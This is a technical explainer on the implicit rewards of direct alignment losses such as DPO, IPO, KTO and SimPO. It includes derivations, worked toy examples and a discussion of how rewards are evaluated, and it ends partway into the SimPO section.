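# Implicit rewards in IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and other direct alignment objectives

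## Preference pairs, the DPO reward and how a reward is tested

Direct alignment trains a language model on human preferences. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. Engineers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then fit a second network, the reward model, to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct alignment skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the language model directly to the judgements with an ordinary loss function.

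A reward remains all the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that their loss contains a score for every response, and that anyone can compute this score from the probabilities that the language model gives to the text. Their subtitle was "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Researchers now call such a score an implicit reward. Some later losses keep the same score and change only how the training uses it, while others compute the score by a different formula. The main methods are:

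- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO): Rafailov and colleagues, 2023
- Identity Preference Optimization (IPO): Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023
- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO): Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024
- Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO): Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024
- Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO): Meng and colleagues, 2024

Direct alignment methods are widely used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant. In Lambert's reading of the comparisons, reinforcement learning still gives slightly better models, and developers keep using direct alignment because it is much simpler. But a loss can produce a good model even if its implicit reward is of little use for judging answers, and the reverse can also happen.

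### Preference pairs and the probability of a response

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). For example, the prompt might be a forum post, and an annotator picks the better of two summaries. The annotator is now often another language model. The Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and a label marking the preferred one.

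The label records which response won, but not by how much. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict, so a response that 51% of raters would prefer can get the same label as one that 99% would prefer.

The model in training is the policy, written π_θ. It produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for each of the n tokens t₁ to tₙ:

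log π_θ(y|x) = log π_θ(t₁|x) + log π_θ(t₂|x, t₁) + … + log π_θ(tₙ|x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum exceeds 0, and an extra token can never raise the total. For example, if every token has probability one half, a response of 20 tokens has a log-probability of about −13.9, and a response of 40 tokens has one of about −27.7. The longer response is about a million times less probable, although each of its tokens is just as likely.

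People often prefer the longer answer, but longer answers tend to have lower raw probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured how often four released chat models gave the preferred response in a pair the higher probability. The rate was between 40% and 42% with raw probabilities, below the 50% expected by chance, and 53% or 54% after a correction for length.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the KL-regularised objective

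To get from choices to numbers one needs a theory of how people choose. Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r(x, y) and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. If they differ by 1, the annotator picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. An ordinary reward model is a network that outputs r directly, and its developers train it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset.

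The model simplifies human preferences, because a single reward per response cannot represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Human preferences do contain such cycles, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods.

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses sampled from the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate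 only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

### Deriving the DPO reward

For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from a policy π. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

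π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, only the KL divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and divided by Z(x).

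This result was older than DPO and hard to use, because Z(x) is a sum over every string the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_opt, and choosing θ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

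L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), with r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

r̂ is the log-ratio reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The loss is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ in place of the network's output. The log-ratio is also a sum of one term per token, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out in detail. These terms can be positive or negative, so unlike the log-probability, the log-ratio reward has no built-in tendency to fall as a response gets longer.

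The implicit reward also determines how much each pair counts during training. The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). Pairs that the reward orders wrongly get a weight above one half, and pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin get a weight near zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

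The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains a counterexample with three responses whose probabilities all depend on a single parameter. When some pairs appeared more often in the data than others, DPO could rank the responses in the wrong order and end with a lower average reward than the untrained policy. The problem disappeared when each pair had ten comparisons.

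### A constant for every prompt

Preference data cannot determine the cancelling term, because adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same too. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every family of rewards that differ only in this way has a member of the log-ratio form. DPO therefore gives up no expressive power, but the constant it assigns to each prompt comes from the log-ratio form rather than from the data.

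A toy case shows the effect. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The log-ratio reward equals the true reward minus 1.03, which is log Z(x), so the differences between responses are exactly right. Suppose that on another prompt every response has a true reward of 5. Shifting probability between responses would not raise the expected reward, so the optimal policy equals the reference model and every log-ratio is 0. These responses therefore get a lower log-ratio reward than response C, whose true reward is only 2.

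Scores for different prompts are therefore comparable only under a further assumption, such as that Z(x) is about the same for every prompt. This would mean that the reference model does about equally well on all of them, which there is seldom much reason to believe.

### Ranking accuracy

The standard measure of a reward stays within prompts and so avoids the problem. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Here are five pairs, each from a different prompt:

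| Pair | Reward of preferred response | Reward of rejected response | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | −0.3 | −2.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | −4.0 | −4.1 | yes |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | no |

The reward ranks three of the five pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 60%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Pair 4 counts as much as pair 2, even though the gap between its two scores is tiny. Accuracy compares scores only within a pair, so it doesn't matter that the preferred response in pair 4 scores far below the rejected one in pair 5. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success, so a tie in pair 5 would raise the accuracy to 70%.

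The term has a second meaning in the literature. Chen and colleagues use "ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher raw probability, and call the measure above "reward accuracy". The two measures can give different results for the same trained model, because one compares raw probabilities and the other compares implicit rewards. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −12, and training moves these to −18 and −13. The log-ratios are +2 and −1, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response.

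The DPO reward often ranks a pair correctly while the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers widened steadily. Yet at the lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the pairs that had started in the wrong order by raw probability had switched to the right one. They consider raw probability the more important measure in practice because users get samples from the policy, not from the probability ratio that defines the reward. That is reasonable for evaluating the policy, but the reward's own ordering is the relevant measure for someone who wants to use the reward to judge other models' answers.

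### Three tests of a reward

Checking whether the reward ranks the preferred response above the rejected one in held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) takes fewer resources than any other test. It needs only a dataset and a few passes through the model.

Best-of-N sampling is a harder test. It generates N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The per-prompt constant doesn't affect this choice either. But a reward might order 90% of pairs correctly and still give one kind of bad answer a very high score. Best-of-N sampling will then select that kind of answer whenever it appears among the N responses, which happens more often as N grows.

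The remaining test is whether the reward trains a good policy. A direct alignment loss trains the policy and its implicit reward together, so researchers evaluate the finished model, most often by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its responses to a baseline's. For example, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and reported win rates of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. Researchers can also use the reward to train a separate policy with reinforcement learning, as they would an ordinary reward model.

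A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs about Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit each point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ordered 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly better than an ordinary reward model at 98.0%, but the same model produced no correct cycles when it had to write them. They explain this using the log-ratio, which measures how much training has changed an answer's probability relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives correct answers a probability of one in a trillion, and training multiplies that by a hundred while leaving the probability of wrong answers unchanged, the reward will separate right from wrong perfectly, but the policy will in practice never write a correct answer.

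Good results in best-of-N selection also don't guarantee good results in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that some reward models scored well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but did worse when used for PPO. These models were either built from a different base model than the policy or trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model works for training. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy's gradient is close to zero and training is very slow.

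It is less clear how often the tests disagree in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, found that reward models with higher scores on its own pairs produced larger gains when used for best-of-N selection on a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to coding and mathematics problems.

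## Rewards measured against a reference model: IPO, KTO and related losses

DPO's loss does not limit its implicit reward. If annotators always prefer the same response in a pair, −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the gap widens until training ends. Several later losses keep the log-ratio reward but push it toward other values. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the pairwise losses, including DPO's, as a distance between the reward gap and a target gap. The target is infinite for DPO and 1/2 for IPO. KTO has no target gap because it compares each response with a shared reference level instead of with another response.

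The optima below are derived assuming that the policy can represent any distribution, as in the DPO derivation. Each is for a single prompt, so the formulas omit x.

### IPO and its finite target

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the published version of their 2023 preprint, start from a family of objectives. The policy should maximise

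E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from μ (the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset), and p(y ≻ y′) is the share of raters who prefer y to y′. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ corresponds to β in DPO.

If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of a preference is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective is the RLHF objective, with the same best policy as DPO. But the log-odds is infinite when q = 1. If every rater prefers y to y′, the best policy therefore gives y′ zero probability, however large τ is and however probable y′ was under the reference model.

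Unanimous preferences are common in data even when they are rare among people. If 80% of raters prefer y and the dataset holds three independent verdicts on the pair, all three favour y about half the time. With a single verdict, the recorded preference is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less affected by this because engineers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, though stopping training early helps.

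IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward being maximised is then p(y ≻ μ), the average chance that y beats a response drawn from μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The argument that gave the DPO reward now gives

τ log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) = p(y ≻ μ) + constant

So τ times the log-ratio equals the average win chance, up to a constant for the prompt.

To turn this into a loss, write h for the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair:

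h(y, y′) = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π_θ(y′)/π_ref(y′))

At the optimum, h must equal (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ, so one could train the model by minimising the squared difference between the two. But the dataset contains only verdicts on single pairs, not the averages p(y ≻ μ) and p(y′ ≻ μ). Azar and colleagues prove that one can replace the difference of averages with a single verdict, scored 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. This changes the expected loss only by a constant, provided that y and y′ are drawn independently from μ.

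Each recorded pair then counts twice, once in each order. With h short for h(y_w, y_l), the two terms are (h − 1/τ)² and h². Their average is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which gives the loss for one pair:

L_IPO = (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the target is 5. Training on a single pair would stop once the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's reached about 148 times its value under the reference model. A larger ratio raises the loss.

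When raters disagree, verdicts for y pull h towards 1/(2τ) and verdicts against it pull h towards −1/(2τ). If a fraction p of raters prefer y, and no other comparisons affect h, it settles at (p − 1/2)/τ. Under DPO, the gap in log-ratios settles at log(p/(1−p))/β. With τ and β both at 0.1, an 80% preference gives a gap of 3 under IPO and about 14 under DPO, while a 99% preference gives 4.9 and about 46.

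Now take three responses, where A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. Let μ be uniform, and count a response drawn against itself as half a win. A's average is (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6, B's is 1/2, and C's is 1/6. The log-ratio gap between neighbours is therefore 1/(3τ), and between A and C it is 2/(3τ). None of the three pairs reaches the target of 1/(2τ) exactly, since the A–C gap must be the sum of the other two. The squared loss settles on a compromise in which neighbours fall short of the target and the outer pair overshoots it. If the reference model is uniform as well, the trained policies are:

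| Response | Average win chance | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0 |

Azar and colleagues tested this case with one copy of each pair, training for 18,000 steps on each of ten random seeds. DPO ended at the deterministic policy for every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large. They used toy problems with three or four possible responses and left language models to future work.

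### How the IPO reward depends on the other responses

A response's average chance of winning, and therefore its log-ratio under IPO, depends on the responses it is compared with. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and two responses have true rewards of 5 and 7. Against opponents with a reward of 0, they win 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 IPO separates their log-ratios by only 0.06. Against opponents with a reward of 6, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the separation is 4.6. DPO would give a gap of 20 in both cases. IPO's order stays the same because under Bradley–Terry the response with the higher reward has the better chance against every opponent. But when the dataset consists mostly of bad answers, IPO gives the good ones similar log-ratios, and a small error in the fitted policy can then reverse their order.

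If preferences contain a cycle, μ can change the order too. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses:

- Response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons.
- Response 2 beats response 3 in 75%.
- Response 3 beats response 1 in 75%.
- Response 4 beats each of the others in 75%.

On average, response 1 does far better than response 3 when μ consists mostly of response 2, but worse when μ consists mostly of response 1.

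It would be natural to blame IPO for this, but DPO has the same dependence. Azar and colleagues show that DPO's optimum matches that of RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward, even when no such reward describes the raters exactly. At the best fit, a small change in any one response's reward r(y) cannot lower the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

average over y′ from μ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = p(y ≻ μ)

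The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win chance has a higher DPO reward. If the dataset draws both members of each pair independently from μ, and DPO has a finite optimum, IPO and DPO therefore rank all the responses to a prompt in the same order. This is true whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

A result reported by Azar and colleagues conflicts with this. In the four-response example, they found that at τ = 0.1 IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. They attributed this to the lopsided 99% preference. But with μ uniform, the average win chances for responses 1 to 4 are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so response 4 must also have the highest DPO reward at the optimum. An uneven sample of pairs or a run that had not converged could have produced their result.

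IPO and DPO can rank responses differently when the responses are paired unevenly. Suppose a dataset compares four responses, P, Q, R and S, in only three pairings. P beats S 99% of the time, R beats S 80% of the time, and Q beats R 80% of the time. IPO adds up the distances from one half, which puts P above S by 0.49/τ and Q above S by (0.30 + 0.30)/τ, so Q outranks P. DPO adds up log-odds, which relative to S are 4.6 for P and 2.8 for Q, so P outranks Q. If the raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, DPO's ranking is correct, and raters would pick P over Q 86% of the time.

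Real preference datasets are sparser still. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that many contain only one comparison per prompt. The loss then fixes one reward gap per prompt, which has the same sign under IPO and DPO. How either reward ranks any other response depends on how the network generalises from other prompts, and the theory does little to predict this. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's optimum is unique only when μ covers every response that the reference model can generate. If μ omits one, the loss has infinitely many minima, which assign different probabilities to the missing response.

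Pairs can be drawn from the policy as it trains, so that the reward is the chance of beating the policy's current answers rather than outdated ones. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that Calandriello and colleagues proved in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on such online data amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the reference model, this equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

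### KTO and its reference point

KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the shape of its loss from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people treat an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, become less sensitive as outcomes move further from that point, and feel losses more keenly than equal gains. Kahneman and Tversky's formula raises the gain or loss to a power, which made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues used the sigmoid σ instead.

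Define the reward relative to the reference point as

u = β(log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − z₀)

A desirable response then contributes λ_D(1 − σ(u)) to the loss, and an undesirable one contributes λ_U σ(u). The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable response therefore has to gain more probability than the policy's typical output. If training raises the log-ratio of everything the policy tends to write, z₀ rises too and the loss hardly improves.

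Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it from the small batch of examples already in memory. They match each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. The result serves as z₀ for the whole batch. They avoid the true pairs because those responses are often deliberately good or bad examples, with unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. No gradient passes through z₀, so it acts as a constant at each step.

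The weights λ_D and λ_U default to 1 and can be adjusted to compensate for unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest a ratio below 1.

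Preference pairs can also be used as KTO data by labeling the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive. Even if both responses are excellent, the rejected one is labeled undesirable.

The gradient of the KTO loss with respect to the model's parameters is the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), multiplied by β, by λ_D or λ_U, and by σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), with a sign that depends on the label. The last factor peaks at u = 0 and vanishes in both directions. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which replaces 1 − σ(u) with −log σ(u) for desirable responses and σ(u) with −log(1 − σ(u)) for undesirable ones. For a desirable response, the factors compare as follows:

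| u | KTO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Both losses have almost no gradient on a desirable response once its reward is high enough. When the reward is very low, the cross-entropy gradient is at its largest, while KTO's is close to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because such an example may be mislabeled, but they acknowledge that KTO can also ignore hard, correctly labeled examples and underfit. To counter this, they suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data.

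### The optimum of KTO and of cross-entropy

Suppose a fraction q of the labels on some response are desirable. Hold z₀ fixed and let the reward take any value, and write s for σ(u). The expected KTO loss is

qλ_D(1 − s) + (1 − q)λ_U s

This is linear in s, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. If q exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), the best s is 1 and the reward goes to plus infinity. If q is smaller, the reward goes to minus infinity. With equal weights the threshold is one half, so under KTO a response that 51% of raters approve of has the same optimal reward as one that 99% approve of.

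The expected cross-entropy loss, −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), is smallest when s = q. The reward is then u = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of approval. It is finite unless the labels are unanimous, and it is much higher for the 99% response than for the 51% one. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, includes a loss of this kind called "bco_pair", which the *DPO Trainer* documentation describes as training a binary classifier whose logit (the log-odds it predicts) serves as the reward.

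The KTO paper's theorems support this. One of them covers two responses with contradictory labels, where a majority p prefers y_a and the rest prefer y_b. In the proof, the KTO loss with equal weights is linear in σ(u_a) and σ(u_b), and raising σ(u_a) and lowering σ(u_b) always reduces it, whatever the size of the majority. The same proof shows that DPO's reward gap stops at log(p/(1 − p)).

Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage of KTO. DPO's optimal policy can still give the minority's choice a higher probability if the reference model favoured it strongly enough, even though DPO's reward ranks the pair correctly. At β = 0.1 and a 60% majority, this happens when the reference model gives y_b more than about 58 times the probability of y_a. The probabilities of whole responses often differ by far more than that, so the case is realistic. KTO keeps pushing the policy towards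 the majority's choice. This helps when the policy has to write the better answer, but it discards the size of the majority, which is useful for scoring answers.

Training stops before rewards reach infinity, however, and a partially trained KTO reward carries more information than its optimum. The training update to a response's reward is proportional to qλ_D − (1 − q)λ_U, so the 99% response's reward rises about fifty times as fast as the 51% one's at first. If responses start from the same reward, appear equally often and don't affect one another through the network, their rewards will rank them by approval rate after any finite amount of training. The sizes of the gaps between those rewards depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

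When the labels come from split preference pairs, a response counts as desirable if it wins its comparison. If both responses are independent draws from μ, q is therefore p(y ≻ μ), the average win probability that IPO uses. All four losses then build their reward from this number. For the four responses with the cycle and a uniform μ, the optima are as follows. DPO and IPO determine only the differences between rewards, so their columns are shifted to average zero.

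| Response | Average win chance | DPO (β × log-ratio) | IPO (τ × log-ratio) | Cross-entropy (u) | KTO (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4975 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −∞ |
| 2 | 0.3775 | −0.54 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −∞ |
| 3 | 0.4375 | −0.28 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −∞ |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.79 | +∞ |

DPO, IPO and cross-entropy rank the responses in the same order. KTO only separates response 4 from the rest, and response 1 is on the wrong side of the threshold by a quarter of a percentage point.

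A reward that separates responses more finely does not necessarily train a better policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the cross-entropy form on Zephyr, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, with one pass through the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Accuracy was 42.5% on GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% for standard KTO, and 43.2% on BIG-Bench Hard reasoning tasks, compared with 52.6%. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered the scores less, by about four points each. These results cover only one model and one dataset, and they measure the policy's own answers, not how well its reward evaluates other answers.

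### Losses that fix the level of the reward

DPO and IPO depend only on gaps, so both can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, trace this to the data. A bare preference is compatible with two good answers, two bad ones, or one of each, and only in the last case does it make sense to push them apart. Their own losses use an extra rating of how much better the winner was. Other researchers have kept the plain pairs and added terms that fix where each reward should sit. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, class three of these as pointwise and set them out in one notation. Let ρ be the log-ratio and v = βρ, with subscripts w and l for the preferred and rejected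 response:

- Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA): −log σ(v_w) − ½ log σ(−v_w) − ½ log σ(−v_l)
- Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO): −log σ(ρ_w − ρ_l) + (ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (ρ_l + 1/(2β))²
- Anchored Preference Optimization, "zero" version (APO-Zero): −σ(v_w) + σ(v_l)

The method used for KTO also gives their optima. Let q again be a response's chance of winning its comparison. At the optimum, NCA's reward v is log(2q), which is zero for a response that wins half the time. It has no lower limit but cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so NCA separates bad responses from mediocre ones more sharply than it separates good ones from each other. If β is 1 and the pairs come from the reference model, the trained policy's probability for each response is 2q times the reference probability.

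On their own, the two squared terms in Cal-DPO would bring βρ to q − 1/2. This is the IPO reward with its free constant chosen so that an average response scores zero. Adding the logistic term widens the gaps between rewards somewhat.

APO-Zero, like KTO, is linear in the sigmoid. Apart from a constant, it is the KTO loss on split pairs with equal weights and z₀ = 0, so its optimum also depends on whether a response is preferred more than half the time. Hugging Face recommends it when the policy writes worse answers than the preferred ones in the dataset. For a policy that already writes better answers, the library offers "apo_down", which lowers the likelihood of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more.

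A fixed level doesn't guarantee that the preferred response gains probability. KTO has its own level, z₀, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the rewards of desirable and undesirable examples both fall if the learning rate is too high. A fixed level also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts when the labels come from pairs. A thumbs-up in such data means only that the response was preferred to the other one, so a mediocre answer gets a high reward if the alternatives were terrible. Independent approval labels would make scores more comparable, to the extent that raters apply the same standard to every prompt.

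### Dividing the log-ratio by length

All these losses add up log-ratios over the tokens of a response. The size of the sum tends to grow with length, because a longer response has more terms. A small, steady shift in the policy's style can therefore give a long response a large reward in either direction. The length-normalised log-ratio divides by the number of tokens n:

r(x, y) = (β/n) · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

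Dividing the log-ratio by response length can change which of two responses gets the higher reward. A 300-token response with a log-ratio of 6 scores 0.02 per token, while a 50-token response with a log-ratio of 4 scores 0.08. DPO gives the longer response the higher reward, while length-normalised DPO gives it to the shorter one. When the two responses have the same number of tokens, both methods always rank them the same way.

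The derivation behind DPO also no longer holds after length normalisation, because β log Z(x) doesn't cancel when it is divided by the lengths of two responses that differ in length. The normalised score is therefore a design choice rather than the reward that the KL-regularised objective implies.

Normalising the log-ratio may still be a good choice. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a loss that uses the normalised log-ratio. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where another language model judges the answers, their model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Their loss also used ratings of preference strength and a learned scale for each prompt, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the normalising contributed.

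Hugging Face offers length-normalised DPO under the name "sigmoid_norm". The documentation gives a single formula for the rewards that the trainer logs, which is β times the log-ratio without length normalisation. By that formula, the logged ranking accuracy of a "sigmoid_norm" run can count a pair as wrong even when the length-normalised scores used in the loss rank it correctly.

For IPO the choice between sum and average matters even more, because its target is a fixed number. Azar and colleagues treat a response as a single action, so their log-ratio is the sum over the whole response. At τ = 0.1 and 200 tokens per response, the target is a gap of 5 in the sum, which requires an average difference of only 0.025 per token. If a programmer averages over tokens and doesn't change τ, the target becomes 5 per token, or 1,000 over the whole response, and the penalty for moving away from the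 reference model almost disappears. Two IPO runs with the same τ are therefore comparable only if both sum the log-ratio or both average it.

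## Rewards computed from the policy alone: SimPO, ORPO and related losses

The log-ratio reward requires a reference model as well as the policy, both to score every response during training and to compute the reward afterwards. Several losses drop the reference model and compute the reward from the policy's log-probabilities alone. Some sum the log-probabilities over the tokens of a response, and others average them. This choice matters more here than it does for log-ratios, because log-probabilities are never positive, so adding tokens can never raise the sum.

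For a response y with n tokens, write

- S = log π_θ(y|x), the summed log-likelihood
- a = S/n, the average log-likelihood
- P = e^a, the geometric mean of the token probabilities
- ρ = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the log-ratio

For example, a response with a = −1 has P = 0.37. The subscripts w and l again mark the preferred and rejected responses.

### SimPO and the average log-likelihood

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-likelihood as the reward, scaled by β:

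r(x, y) = βa = (β/n) · log π_θ(y|x)

The loss for one pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ)

This is the DPO loss with a different reward and an added constant, the target margin γ. The weight of a pair in the gradient is σ(γ − βa_w + βa_l), which falls below one half only when the preferred response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by more than γ. In DPO, the weight falls below one half as soon as the preferred response has the higher reward. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5, though a β of 10 worked better in some of their settings. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response reaches the margin when its P is about 1.65 times that of the rejected one.

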